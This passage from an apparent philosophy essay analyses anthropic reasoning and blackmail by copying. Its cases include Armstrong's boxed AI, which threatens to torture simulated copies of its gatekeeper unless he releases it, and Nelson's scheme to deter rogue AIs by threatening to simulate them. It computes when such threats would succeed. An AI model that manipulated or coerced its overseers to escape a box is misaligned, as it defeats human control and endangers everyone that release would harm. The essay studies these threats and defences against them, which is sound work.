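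Another objection is that a copy can't open the real box. Dave's choice affects the world only if he is the original, and the original ought to refuse. This settles the question for a gatekeeper who cares only about keeping the AI in, but not for one who fears torture, because a copy's answer determines what happens to that copy. Similarly, Dup had a reason to surrender even though his controls weren't connected to a bomb.

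One reader asked why the AI would negotiate with a copy when it could simply torture him. It negotiates because it wants to influence the original, who will doubt that he is the original only if he believes that many copies are having exactly this conversation.

### A threat that is probably false

Suppose that, given these doubts, an outsider judging the AI's abilities would see only a 0.1% chance that it has made a million copies of Dave, and a 99.9% chance that it has made none. The outsider has no doubt about his own identity. How likely should Dave think it is that he is a copy?

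Elga's principle doesn't answer this because it doesn't specify how much credence to give the world with copies. Armstrong describes two popular rules for setting that credence.

The *self-sampling assumption* starts with the outsider's probability for each possible world. Within each world, a person then reasons as if he had been picked at random from a "reference class" of the people who exist there. Suppose the class contains only people in Dave's exact state. Dave keeps the 0.1% for the world with copies and divides it among 1,000,001 people, a million of whom are copies:

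P(copy) = 0.001 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,001 ≈ 0.1%.

The *self-indication assumption* tells him to reason as if he had been picked from all the people he might be, across all the possible worlds. A world with more people in his state therefore gets more weight:

| | Outsider's probability | People in Dave's state | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| A million copies | 0.001 | 1,000,001 | 1,000.001 |

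The weights add up to 1,001. The copies' share of this is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, so

P(copy) = 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 99.9%.

If an outsider would give the threat probability q of being true and the AI claims N copies, Dave's credence that he is a copy is qN / (N + 1) under self-sampling and qN / (1 + qN) under self-indication. Under self-sampling, it can never exceed q, no matter how many copies the AI claims. Under self-indication, it depends on the product qN, so even if Dave thought the threat only one in a million likely to be true, the AI could bring him back to 99.9% by claiming a billion copies. He is safe from this only if q falls faster than N grows.

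The 99.9% figure is hard to accept. A colleague who reads the transcript the next day, and whom the AI never threatened to copy, should still think there is only a 0.1% chance the copies exist. Dave has no more information about the machine than she does, yet he should be almost certain they exist.

Bostrom's *Presumptuous Philosopher* is a larger version of the same problem. In it, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics favours neither. Before physicists can run an experiment to settle the matter, a philosopher offers bets at a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe, based only on the self-indication assumption. Armstrong adds that the argument works only if the larger universe also contains about a trillion trillion times as many such philosophers, because if there were only one, an observer there would be correspondingly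 less likely to be him.

Rejecting the self-indication assumption also has a drawback. The assumption gives the popular answer of one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem, so anyone who rejects the assumption but wants to keep that answer needs another argument for it.

The self-sampling assumption gives the 0.1% figure only because the reference class was so narrow. Armstrong notes that as the class grows, the rule's results become more like those of self-indication. Suppose Dave's class also includes eight billion other people. If there are no copies, a person picked at random has about one chance in eight billion of being in Dave's state. If there are a million copies, the chance is about one in eight thousand. Dave is therefore about a million times more likely to find himself in that state if the copies exist, which raises his credence in being a copy to near 99.9%. To keep the lower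 figure, he needs a reason for leaving everyone else out of the class other than disliking the result.

### What the gatekeeper should do

Suppose Dave thinks releasing the AI would be a catastrophe, and cares about this whether he is the original or a copy. Let T be how bad it is for one copy to be tortured, and C how bad releasing the AI would be. The copies already exist, as in Alexander's version, and whether each one is tortured depends on its own answer, as in Armstrong's.

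A causal reasoner holds everyone else's choices fixed. Releasing the AI saves him from T if he is a copy and causes C if he is the original. He should therefore release it when pT is greater than (1 − p)C, where p is his credence that he is a copy. Caring about the other copies makes no difference, since he can't affect what happens to them.

An evidential reasoner treats the choices as linked. If he releases the AI, so does the original, and C happens for certain. He weighs this against pT if he fears only for himself, or against the expected torture of all the copies if he counts them equally.

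The table shows how bad a catastrophe each gatekeeper would accept, in multiples of T. A gatekeeper releases the AI if C is below his figure.

| How he reasons | Copies certain | 0.1% likely, self-sampling with the narrow class | 0.1% likely, self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Evidentially, fearing only for himself | Just under 1 | 0.001 | Just under 1 |
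| Evidentially, counting every copy | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 999,000 |

With a single duplicate, linked choices at most doubled the torture needed to make Dr. Evil surrender. With a million copies, they multiply the torture needed by about a million. Suppose Dave considers release 100,000 times as bad as his own torture and is sure that the copies exist. If he reasons causally, he should agree to let the AI out, because he is almost certainly a copy, whose answer can't free it. If he reasons evidentially and fears only for himself, he should refuse, because if he agrees, the original Dave will also agree and free the AI.

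Concern for the copies removes this protection. An evidential reasoner who counts every copy must weigh a million tortures against one catastrophe. If release would kill eight billion people and nothing else about it matters, he should give in only if he considers one copy's thousand years of torture worse than 8,000 deaths. If he thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that the copies exist, and doesn't revise that estimate, he would have to consider it worse than eight million deaths.

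The 999,000 figure comes from counting the copies twice, as Dr. Evil did with Dup. Armstrong's decision theory uses only the outsider's 0.1%, which gives a threshold of 1,000 for a gatekeeper who adds up everyone's suffering. A causal reasoner who uses self-indication has the same threshold, even though he is almost certain that the copies exist.

Armstrong treats the Presumptuous Philosopher similarly. An altruist who adds up everyone's gains can reasonably accept the extreme odds, because in the larger universe trillions of trillions of philosophers all win the same bet. A selfish philosopher gains only once if he is right, so he should bet at even odds. This explains why someone might act as if the larger universe were nearly certain without believing it. It helps a selfish Dave less, because he and his copies, like Dr. Evil and Dup, don't all win or lose together.

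A gatekeeper could also try a brain race. One reader of the case suggested that Dave resolve to have a future friendly AI simulate vast numbers of gatekeepers in his situation and reward those who refuse. The friendly AI could use the resources of a galaxy, while the boxed AI has only its own hardware, so Dave would be more likely to be in a rewarding simulation than a punishing one. But he would have to be confident that people will build the friendly AI and honour his promise, and the total rewards would have to outweigh the torture.

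Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* describes an AI that claims to have created a trillion simulated beings and promises endless euphoria to those who open the box and eternal torment to those who don't. If eternal torment is infinitely bad, one copy is enough, because even a 0.1% chance of being that copy outweighs any finite catastrophe. But an AI that makes such threats might also torment people forever once it is free. If Dave thinks there is any chance of that, his expected loss is infinite whether or not he opens the box, so he can't use expected value to decide which is worse.

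## Whether indifference among copies makes an agent exploitable

Dave's way of reasoning seems to make him vulnerable to anyone who can copy him, or persuade him that they have, whatever he decides about the box. Calling such an agent exploitable can mean that a clever bookmaker could take his money, or that a threatener could make him obey. These charges need separate answers, because a man can bet sensibly on who he is and still give in to every threat.

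### A ticket that pays only the original

Suppose a bookmaker visits an original and his N duplicates, who are all in the same subjective state. He sells each of them a ticket that pays €1 if its holder is the original. Each man pays his credence p in being the original, since that is the ticket's expected value to him. The bookmaker collects p from N + 1 men and pays €1 to one of them, so the men's total gain is

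1 − (N + 1)p.

They break even only if p = 1/(N + 1), which is the credence Elga's principle gives them. If p is higher, the bookmaker profits. If p is lower, he can profit by buying such tickets from the men instead. He doesn't need to know which man is the original until it is time to pay, so he has no unfair advantage over them.

With one duplicate, the results are:

| Credence in being the original | Original's gain | Duplicate's gain | Total |
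|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €0.50 | −€0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | €0.10 | −€0.90 | −€0.80 |
| 100% | 0 | −€1 | −€1 |

With nine duplicates, ten men who were all certain of being the original would lose €9 between them.

The totals support Elga, but the original loses nothing. If he stays certain of who he is, he pays €1 for a ticket that pays him €1. Charybdis's bets cost Morgan her own money, whereas here the duplicate bears the whole loss, and Dr. Evil said before the letter came that he didn't care about duplicates.

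O'Leary can't dismiss the loss so easily, because the money is all his. Suppose the bookmaker comes to the trunk at each awakening and offers a ticket that pays €1 if it is now 1:00. If O'Leary is certain both times that it is 1:00, he pays €1 for each ticket but only one pays out, so he loses €1. He could have foreseen this loss before he fell asleep.

Even so, his certainty may not be the cause of his loss. Suppose he is certain that it is 1:00 but also expects to make the same choice at 2:00. If he treats the two choices as linked, he will calculate that buying at a price of x brings him 1 − 2x in total, so he will pay no more than 50 cents. He loses money only if he is certain of the hour and also reasons causally, taking his later choice as given. The bookmaker's profit shows that this combination is bad, but not whether O'Leary should give up the certainty or the causal reasoning.

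Dr. Evil and Dup each have their own money, so anyone adding up their gains must first decide how much each man's money matters. The break-even price is 50 cents if both men matter equally, and €1 if only the original matters. This fits Adlam's claim that such credences restate what a person cares about. Pointing to the group's losses won't persuade anyone who doesn't already care about the group.

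Still, the fact that the original breaks even doesn't justify the defiant villain's choice. A selfish man cares about his own money, and the villain doesn't know whether he is the one who breaks even or the one who loses €1. The original's results could reassure him only if he already knew that he was the original.

When a bookmaker profits from two football fans who each back their own team, neither fan need be irrational, because they have watched different matches and read different newspapers. Dr. Evil and Dup have the same apparent evidence, so Dr. Evil can't defend himself by saying that bookmakers routinely profit from disagreement.

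One could also object to counting tickets at all. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) objects in this way to the argument that Beauty should answer one third because a third of awakenings follow heads. According to the paper, the argument rests on confusing the weight of an event with its probability. But the paper is about dividing credence between heads and tails. Dr. Evil and Dup resemble the two awakenings after tails, and the paper describes giving those two equal credence as generally uncontroversial.

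Someone who can predict a person accurately may be able to take her money whatever she believes about copies. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer. A buyer may pay $1 for box A or for box B, or buy neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. He can't have predicted that she would buy both, so at least one box contains $3. A causal reasoner must therefore think that one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50. She buys that box and, if the seller predicted correctly, finds it empty. The seller could predict her very accurately with an exact copy of her, but her loss doesn't depend on any doubt about who she is.

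### Several rounds of the brain race

Obeying a threat can be sensible, as when a man hands his wallet to an armed robber, whereas accepting a bet that is sure to lose is a mistake. The complaint about Elga's principle is that it lets a threatener with a copying machine coerce people he can't reach.

Elga's worry about the brain race is a version of this complaint. If a copies face torture for refusing and b copies face it for surrendering, a selfish villain who values the plan at V and dreads the torture at L surrenders, as before, only if

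(a − b)L > V.

The table follows the race for V = 20 and L = 30. The last three rounds use numbers of the size Elga mentions.

| PDF's copies (a) | Dr. Evil's copies (b) | Credence in being Dr. Evil | (a − b)L | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 30 | Surrender |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 0 | Refuse |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 30 | Surrender |
| 2 | 300 | 0.33% | −8,940 | Refuse |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.03% | 81,000 | Surrender |
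| 3,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.00005% | −59,910,000 | Refuse |

Dr. Evil only has to match the PDF's number of copies, because equal numbers of tortures cancel out and leave his plan as a reason not to surrender. He could also use a worse torture instead of more brains. If his brains faced a loss of M each, he would surrender only if aL − bM exceeded V. If he used a single brain facing a loss of 300, the PDF would have to make eleven copies.

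The PDF's one advantage in this contest is that it can ask Dup how many brains he remembers installing in the battlestation, even though it can't get in to count them.

After the first round, somebody always suffers if both sides do what they said they would. The brains in the battlestation suffer if everyone surrenders (300 of them in the fifth round), and the PDF's copies suffer if everyone refuses. A selfish Dr. Evil doesn't mind this while he is installing the brains, because he is still certain that he isn't one of them.

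The PDF needs many more copies when the villain's choice is linked to his duplicates' choices. If he reasons evidentially and wants the plan to succeed whoever he is, refusing gives him V for certain, and he surrenders only if (a − b)L exceeds V(a + b + 1). Against 300 brains, the PDF needs at least 1,503 copies to make him surrender, whereas 301 would be enough for the causal villain.

Elga dislikes the idea of the race deciding the fate of the Earth. Laurens Walleghem's 2026 thesis, *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, supports Elga's answer of one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem, but also calls it "somewhat unsettling" that the indifference principle favours situations with many duplicates.

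The indifference principle could be true even if following it makes an agent exploitable. Suppose a shopkeeper learns that a forger has made 300 perfect copies of a rare banknote. She should doubt the one in her till, and doubt it more if he prints thousands. The forger can change what she ought to believe by changing the facts, but that gives her no reason to trust the note. Dr. Evil's enemies, and Dr. Evil himself, can likewise change what he ought to believe about who he is by changing how many people are in his subjective state.

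It is still odd that the decision matters so little to the man who makes it. With 1,000,001 copies on the PDF's side and a million on his own, surrendering is better for him by 10 divided by 2,000,002, or about 0.000005. Yet if he is Dr. Evil, the Earth's survival depends on his choice. He is nearly indifferent because he is selfish, reasons causally, and is almost sure that he isn't Dr. Evil. Someone who dislikes this result can reject his selfishness or his causal reasoning without rejecting his belief about who he is.

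### Refusing before and after the threat arrives

When Armstrong published his story, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he always presses the reset button in situations like Dave's, and so will never find himself in one. He reasoned that an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know that he would switch it off, and would see no point in making the threat. He wasn't relying on being quick enough to stop the torture, since the AI could already have carried it out.

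Another reader noticed a gap in this defence. The AI could simulate many people who resemble Yudkowsky in most ways but don't press the button. He could be confident that he wasn't one of them, but he might still pity them, so the AI could use them as hostages.

Yudkowsky's defence is a form of *precommitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to a response. An ordinary blackmail case shows why this can help. Suppose a blackmailer demands something worth 20 to his victim and threatens her with a loss of 30. He always threatens people he knows will give in, and with probability e he threatens people he knows will refuse. A policy of giving in loses her 20, while a policy of refusing loses her 30e on average. Refusing is therefore the better policy if e is below two thirds.

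Once the blackmailer has threatened her, e no longer matters. She loses 20 if she pays and 30 if she refuses, so she will pay if she considers only the consequences of her act. If the blackmailer can foresee this, her earlier resolve to refuse is useless unless something holds her to it.

Like the blackmailer's victim, Dr. Evil would have chosen to refuse before the letter came. She changes her mind because it is too late to deter the blackmailer, but he changes his because he no longer knows whether he is the original or a duplicate.

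Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a general theory of such cases in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their agent, Fiona, faces a blackmailer who can predict her. Even with his letter in hand, she would reason that if her way of deciding led to refusal, he would have foreseen it and never sent the letter. She would therefore refuse, and because he can predict this, he leaves her alone.

Under the theory, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of a mathematical function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that everything that computes the same function gives the same result, so her choice counts as fixing all of those results together. This applies to the threatener's prediction as well as to the linked choices of an original and duplicates. If the PDF decides whether to build Dup by working out what Dr. Evil would do, its calculation matches his decision, and it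 never duplicates a Dr. Evil who would refuse.

This reasoning is hardest to accept once the letter has arrived, because Fiona then seems to be ignoring what she can see. Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect some readers to keep resisting the idea of refusing in real life. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he thinks the theory is wrong and publishes a report in which he advised a journal to ask for major revisions. Schwarz, who also proposed the rule for dividing beliefs when one person becomes two, thinks causal decision theory handles blackmail correctly.

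Critics can agree that it is good to be known as someone who refuses, but they deny that this makes refusing rational once the threat exists. If a demon tortured all rational people, it would be good to be irrational, but that wouldn't make an irrational act rational. The blackmailer, like the demon, rewards people for having a certain character, and Fiona's reward should already have been not getting a letter.

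Her defenders have an answer that depends on copying. Suppose the blackmailer predicts his victim by showing the letter to an exact simulation of her, and that she gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the real victim. If she is the simulation, refusing prevents the real threat and saves the real victim at least 20. If she is the real victim, refusing costs her an extra 10. Refusing is therefore better by at least

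½ × 20 − ½ × 10 = 5.

Even a causal reasoner should refuse on these figures, but only if the simulated victim wants to save the real one's money, just as the simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem had to care about filling a box she would never open. A selfish duplicate who faces torture for refusing has no such motive, so the PDF's threat exploits selfishness as much as uncertainty.

The defence also depends on how the threatener predicts the victim's response. According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, functional decision theory applies most clearly when the predictor simulates a person's thinking. It is less clear what the theory recommends when the predictor relies on how other people in the same category have behaved. An AI with a complete scan of Dave will learn that he is resolved to refuse, but one that knows only that most tired gatekeepers give in will threaten him anyway,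 and he will have to carry out his refusal even though it did not prevent the threat.

Few people would want to refuse every threat regardless of its size. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies a different protection, in which an agent adopts an extra goal so that threats will target that goal instead of what really matters. In some prompts, the researchers instruct a language model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to weak ones. One of their weak threats comes from a protester who says he will stop watering his houseplants unless a manufacturer drops a product. Under this rule, Dr. Evil would surrender because the PDF's threat is severe and entirely credible, but Dave could refuse if he thought the AI was bluffing. The rule also gives serious threateners a strong reason to make their threats more credible.

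### Contests of commitment

Refusal works badly against a threatener who has committed himself to threatening everybody, including people he knows will refuse. In the blackmail example, e is then 1, and the policy of refusing loses 30 instead of 20. The threatener loses too, since he spends resources on a punishment that gains him nothing. One of Armstrong's readers observed that the advantage seems to go to whichever side makes its commitment known first, and concluded that anyone who ever expects to blackmail people should announce now that he will ignore their commitments to refuse.

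Potential victims can respond by announcing that they will ignore *that* announcement. Like the brain race, this contest has no natural end, and if both sides do what they announced, they get the outcome each was trying to avoid.

A threatener's commitment affects the victim only if she believes in it, and believing in it may take work, such as inspecting an AI's code or following a long proof. Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, asked why she should do this work when she would be better off if the threatener couldn't commit.

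Somebody replied that the AI might have committed itself to carry out the threat if she refuses to inspect its code. Dai accepted that she should inspect the code if she already believed this, but he asked how she could have come to believe it rather than believing that the AI has made no such commitment. The reply leaves the same problem unsolved, because a commitment to punish people who don't look is another commitment that she hasn't checked.

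Elga avoids Dai's question by stipulating that Dr. Evil already knows the PDF is honest. Dr. Evil might have done better to burn his letters unread. If the PDF foresaw this, it would have no reason to make a duplicate. But this policy helps him less once he knows what such letters contain, because if he suspects that an unopened envelope holds the PDF's threat, he already has most of the doubt about whether he is a duplicate.

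An agent can also be copied too early for a resolution to help. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, describes a dishonest researcher who has stolen an AI agent's original source code and is deciding whether to release a virus to extort money from the agent. After the theft but before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself and could commit to refusing all such demands. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal reasoner won't do so, because it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own and concludes that rewriting itself won't affect what the researcher learns from the copy. He can therefore expect it to remain the kind of agent that pays. They think evidential reasoners have similar trouble.

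Dr. Evil could protect his plan by setting the bomb to launch automatically and destroying every means of stopping it. When the letter arrives, he can go through the motions of surrender. If he is Dup, he may escape the torture, and if he is Dr. Evil, the launch still goes ahead. A resolution not to surrender would have been copied into Dup with the rest of his mind, and Dup would have been tortured for acting on it. The automatic launch protects the plan even if every copy is terrified. Dave's employers could use the same method by giving him a terminal but no power to open the box, and an AI that knew this would gain nothing by frightening him.

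### Promising simulations to deter or reward

Three years before Armstrong's story, Rolf Nelson proposed using this kind of threat against a dangerous AI. In his scenario, people in 2040 build either a friendly AI or a rogue one that wants only to compute some quantity to 400 decimal places and will convert the whole Earth into a computer to do it. In 2007, someone publicly promises that if the friendly AI comes first, he will have it create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. He will let the copy finish its calculation if it spares humanity, but will switch it off before it finishes if it tries to destroy humanity.

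A real rogue AI that has read the promise can't be sure that it isn't the copy. Nelson also suggested a more ambitious promise. In 2050, the person who made this promise would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then act as though he had made that one.

In *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), Nelson tried to work out the odds for AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter. In his scenario, a coin toss decides whether Alice gets to build a friendly AI or Bob builds AIXI by mistake. If Alice wins, her AI will simulate the AIXI that Bob would have built. Nelson gives AIXI a payoff of 1 for taking over the real world, 0 for trying to take over a simulated one, and 0.999 for leaving people reasonably free in either case. If q is AIXI's credence that it is simulated, trying to take over has an expected payoff of 1 − q, so it should leave people free if q is above 0.001.

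AIXI favours hypotheses that a short program can describe, and each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability. The threat can work until the description of the simulated AIXI's situation is about ten bits longer than the description of the real one's, which makes the simulation roughly 1,000 times less probable. A small probability is enough because AIXI gives up little by cooperating.

Nelson later found Elga's paper and wrote in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that it describes a similar approach, with humans instead of AIs. But the indifference principle wouldn't give Nelson the odds he needs. Elga's principle applies only within a single possible world, and Nelson's real and simulated AIs are in different ones, because the real AI exists if Bob wins and the simulated AI exists if Alice wins. Nelson also guessed that Elga, if asked whether he would really let himself be deterred,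 would honestly answer "No", though Nelson admitted that nobody could test this.

The threat works only on an AI that can get what it wants in a simulation. An AI that wants to calculate something can, because a calculation done inside a simulation is just as real as one done outside. But an AI that wanted to make as many real paperclips as possible might reason that nothing it did in a simulation would affect their number, and so act as if it weren't in one. Nelson lists related cases in which the threat could fail, including an AI whose designers have given it an axiom that its world isn't simulated, or a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it.

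Critics added that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world, so anyone who later simulated it would find it already committed to ignoring them. But with Nelson's payoffs, this helps the AI only if its credence that it is unsimulated is above 0.999, and in that case it would have taken over anyway. It could help a less confident AI only if whoever made the threat would give up on punishing copies that can't understand it, so the two sides are again competing to commit first.

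Nelson says that in several of these cases the AI would be irrational, because AIs in its situation would do better *on average* if they took the simulation seriously. Like the bookmaker's total, this average combines the results of many agents, and a selfish AI could ask why it should care about it. He thinks the strategy has only a small chance of success but is worth considering given the stakes. *Message to Any Future AI* later took up Nelson's idea and also suggested that an AI may be inside several levels of simulation without knowing how many, so escaping from one would not show that it had reached the real world.

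In an earlier draft, Nelson had imagined the AI fighting back much as Dr. Evil does. It could create many happy copies of itself that share its experiences for a time and later receive large rewards. Until the rewards begin, it can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, so it expects to benefit. Nelson noticed a difficulty that Elga doesn't discuss. Once the rewards are due and none have come, the original knows that it isn't a copy and loses interest in providing them. Because it can foresee this, it won't make the copies unless it can put them beyond its own reach, for example in a self-sufficient pod in space. Nelson later marked the draft as out of date because he no longer thought AIXI would behave this way, but the difficulty applies to any selfish agent that recruits copies of itself.

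The reader who advised Dave to have a future friendly AI reward simulated gatekeepers called these copies "defensive simulations". Each copy that kept the AI boxed would get a surprise party and then a blissful life. To see how far this would help, suppose Dave is selfish and sure that the boxed AI has made a million copies of him, each of which will suffer torture of T if it refuses. He thinks there is a 10% chance that people will build the friendly AI and keep his promise, in which case there will be b rewarded copies, each gaining R.

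Under the self-sampling assumption with a narrow class, his credence that he is one of the b rewarded copies can't exceed 10%, however many there are. If b is enormous, refusing is worth about 0.1R − 0.9T, so the reward has to be at least nine times as good as the torture is bad. Under the self-indication assumption, the comparison is between 0.1bR and 1,000,000T, so ten million rewards, each as good as the torture is bad, would be enough. The same reader warned that the defence fails for people who think no amount of bliss makes up for severe torture.

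Dave, like Nelson, would also have trouble following through. If he refuses and wakes the next day with neither torture nor a party, he has good evidence that he is the original. If he is selfish, he then gains nothing by spending a galaxy's resources on gatekeepers who only seem to remember his evening at the terminal.
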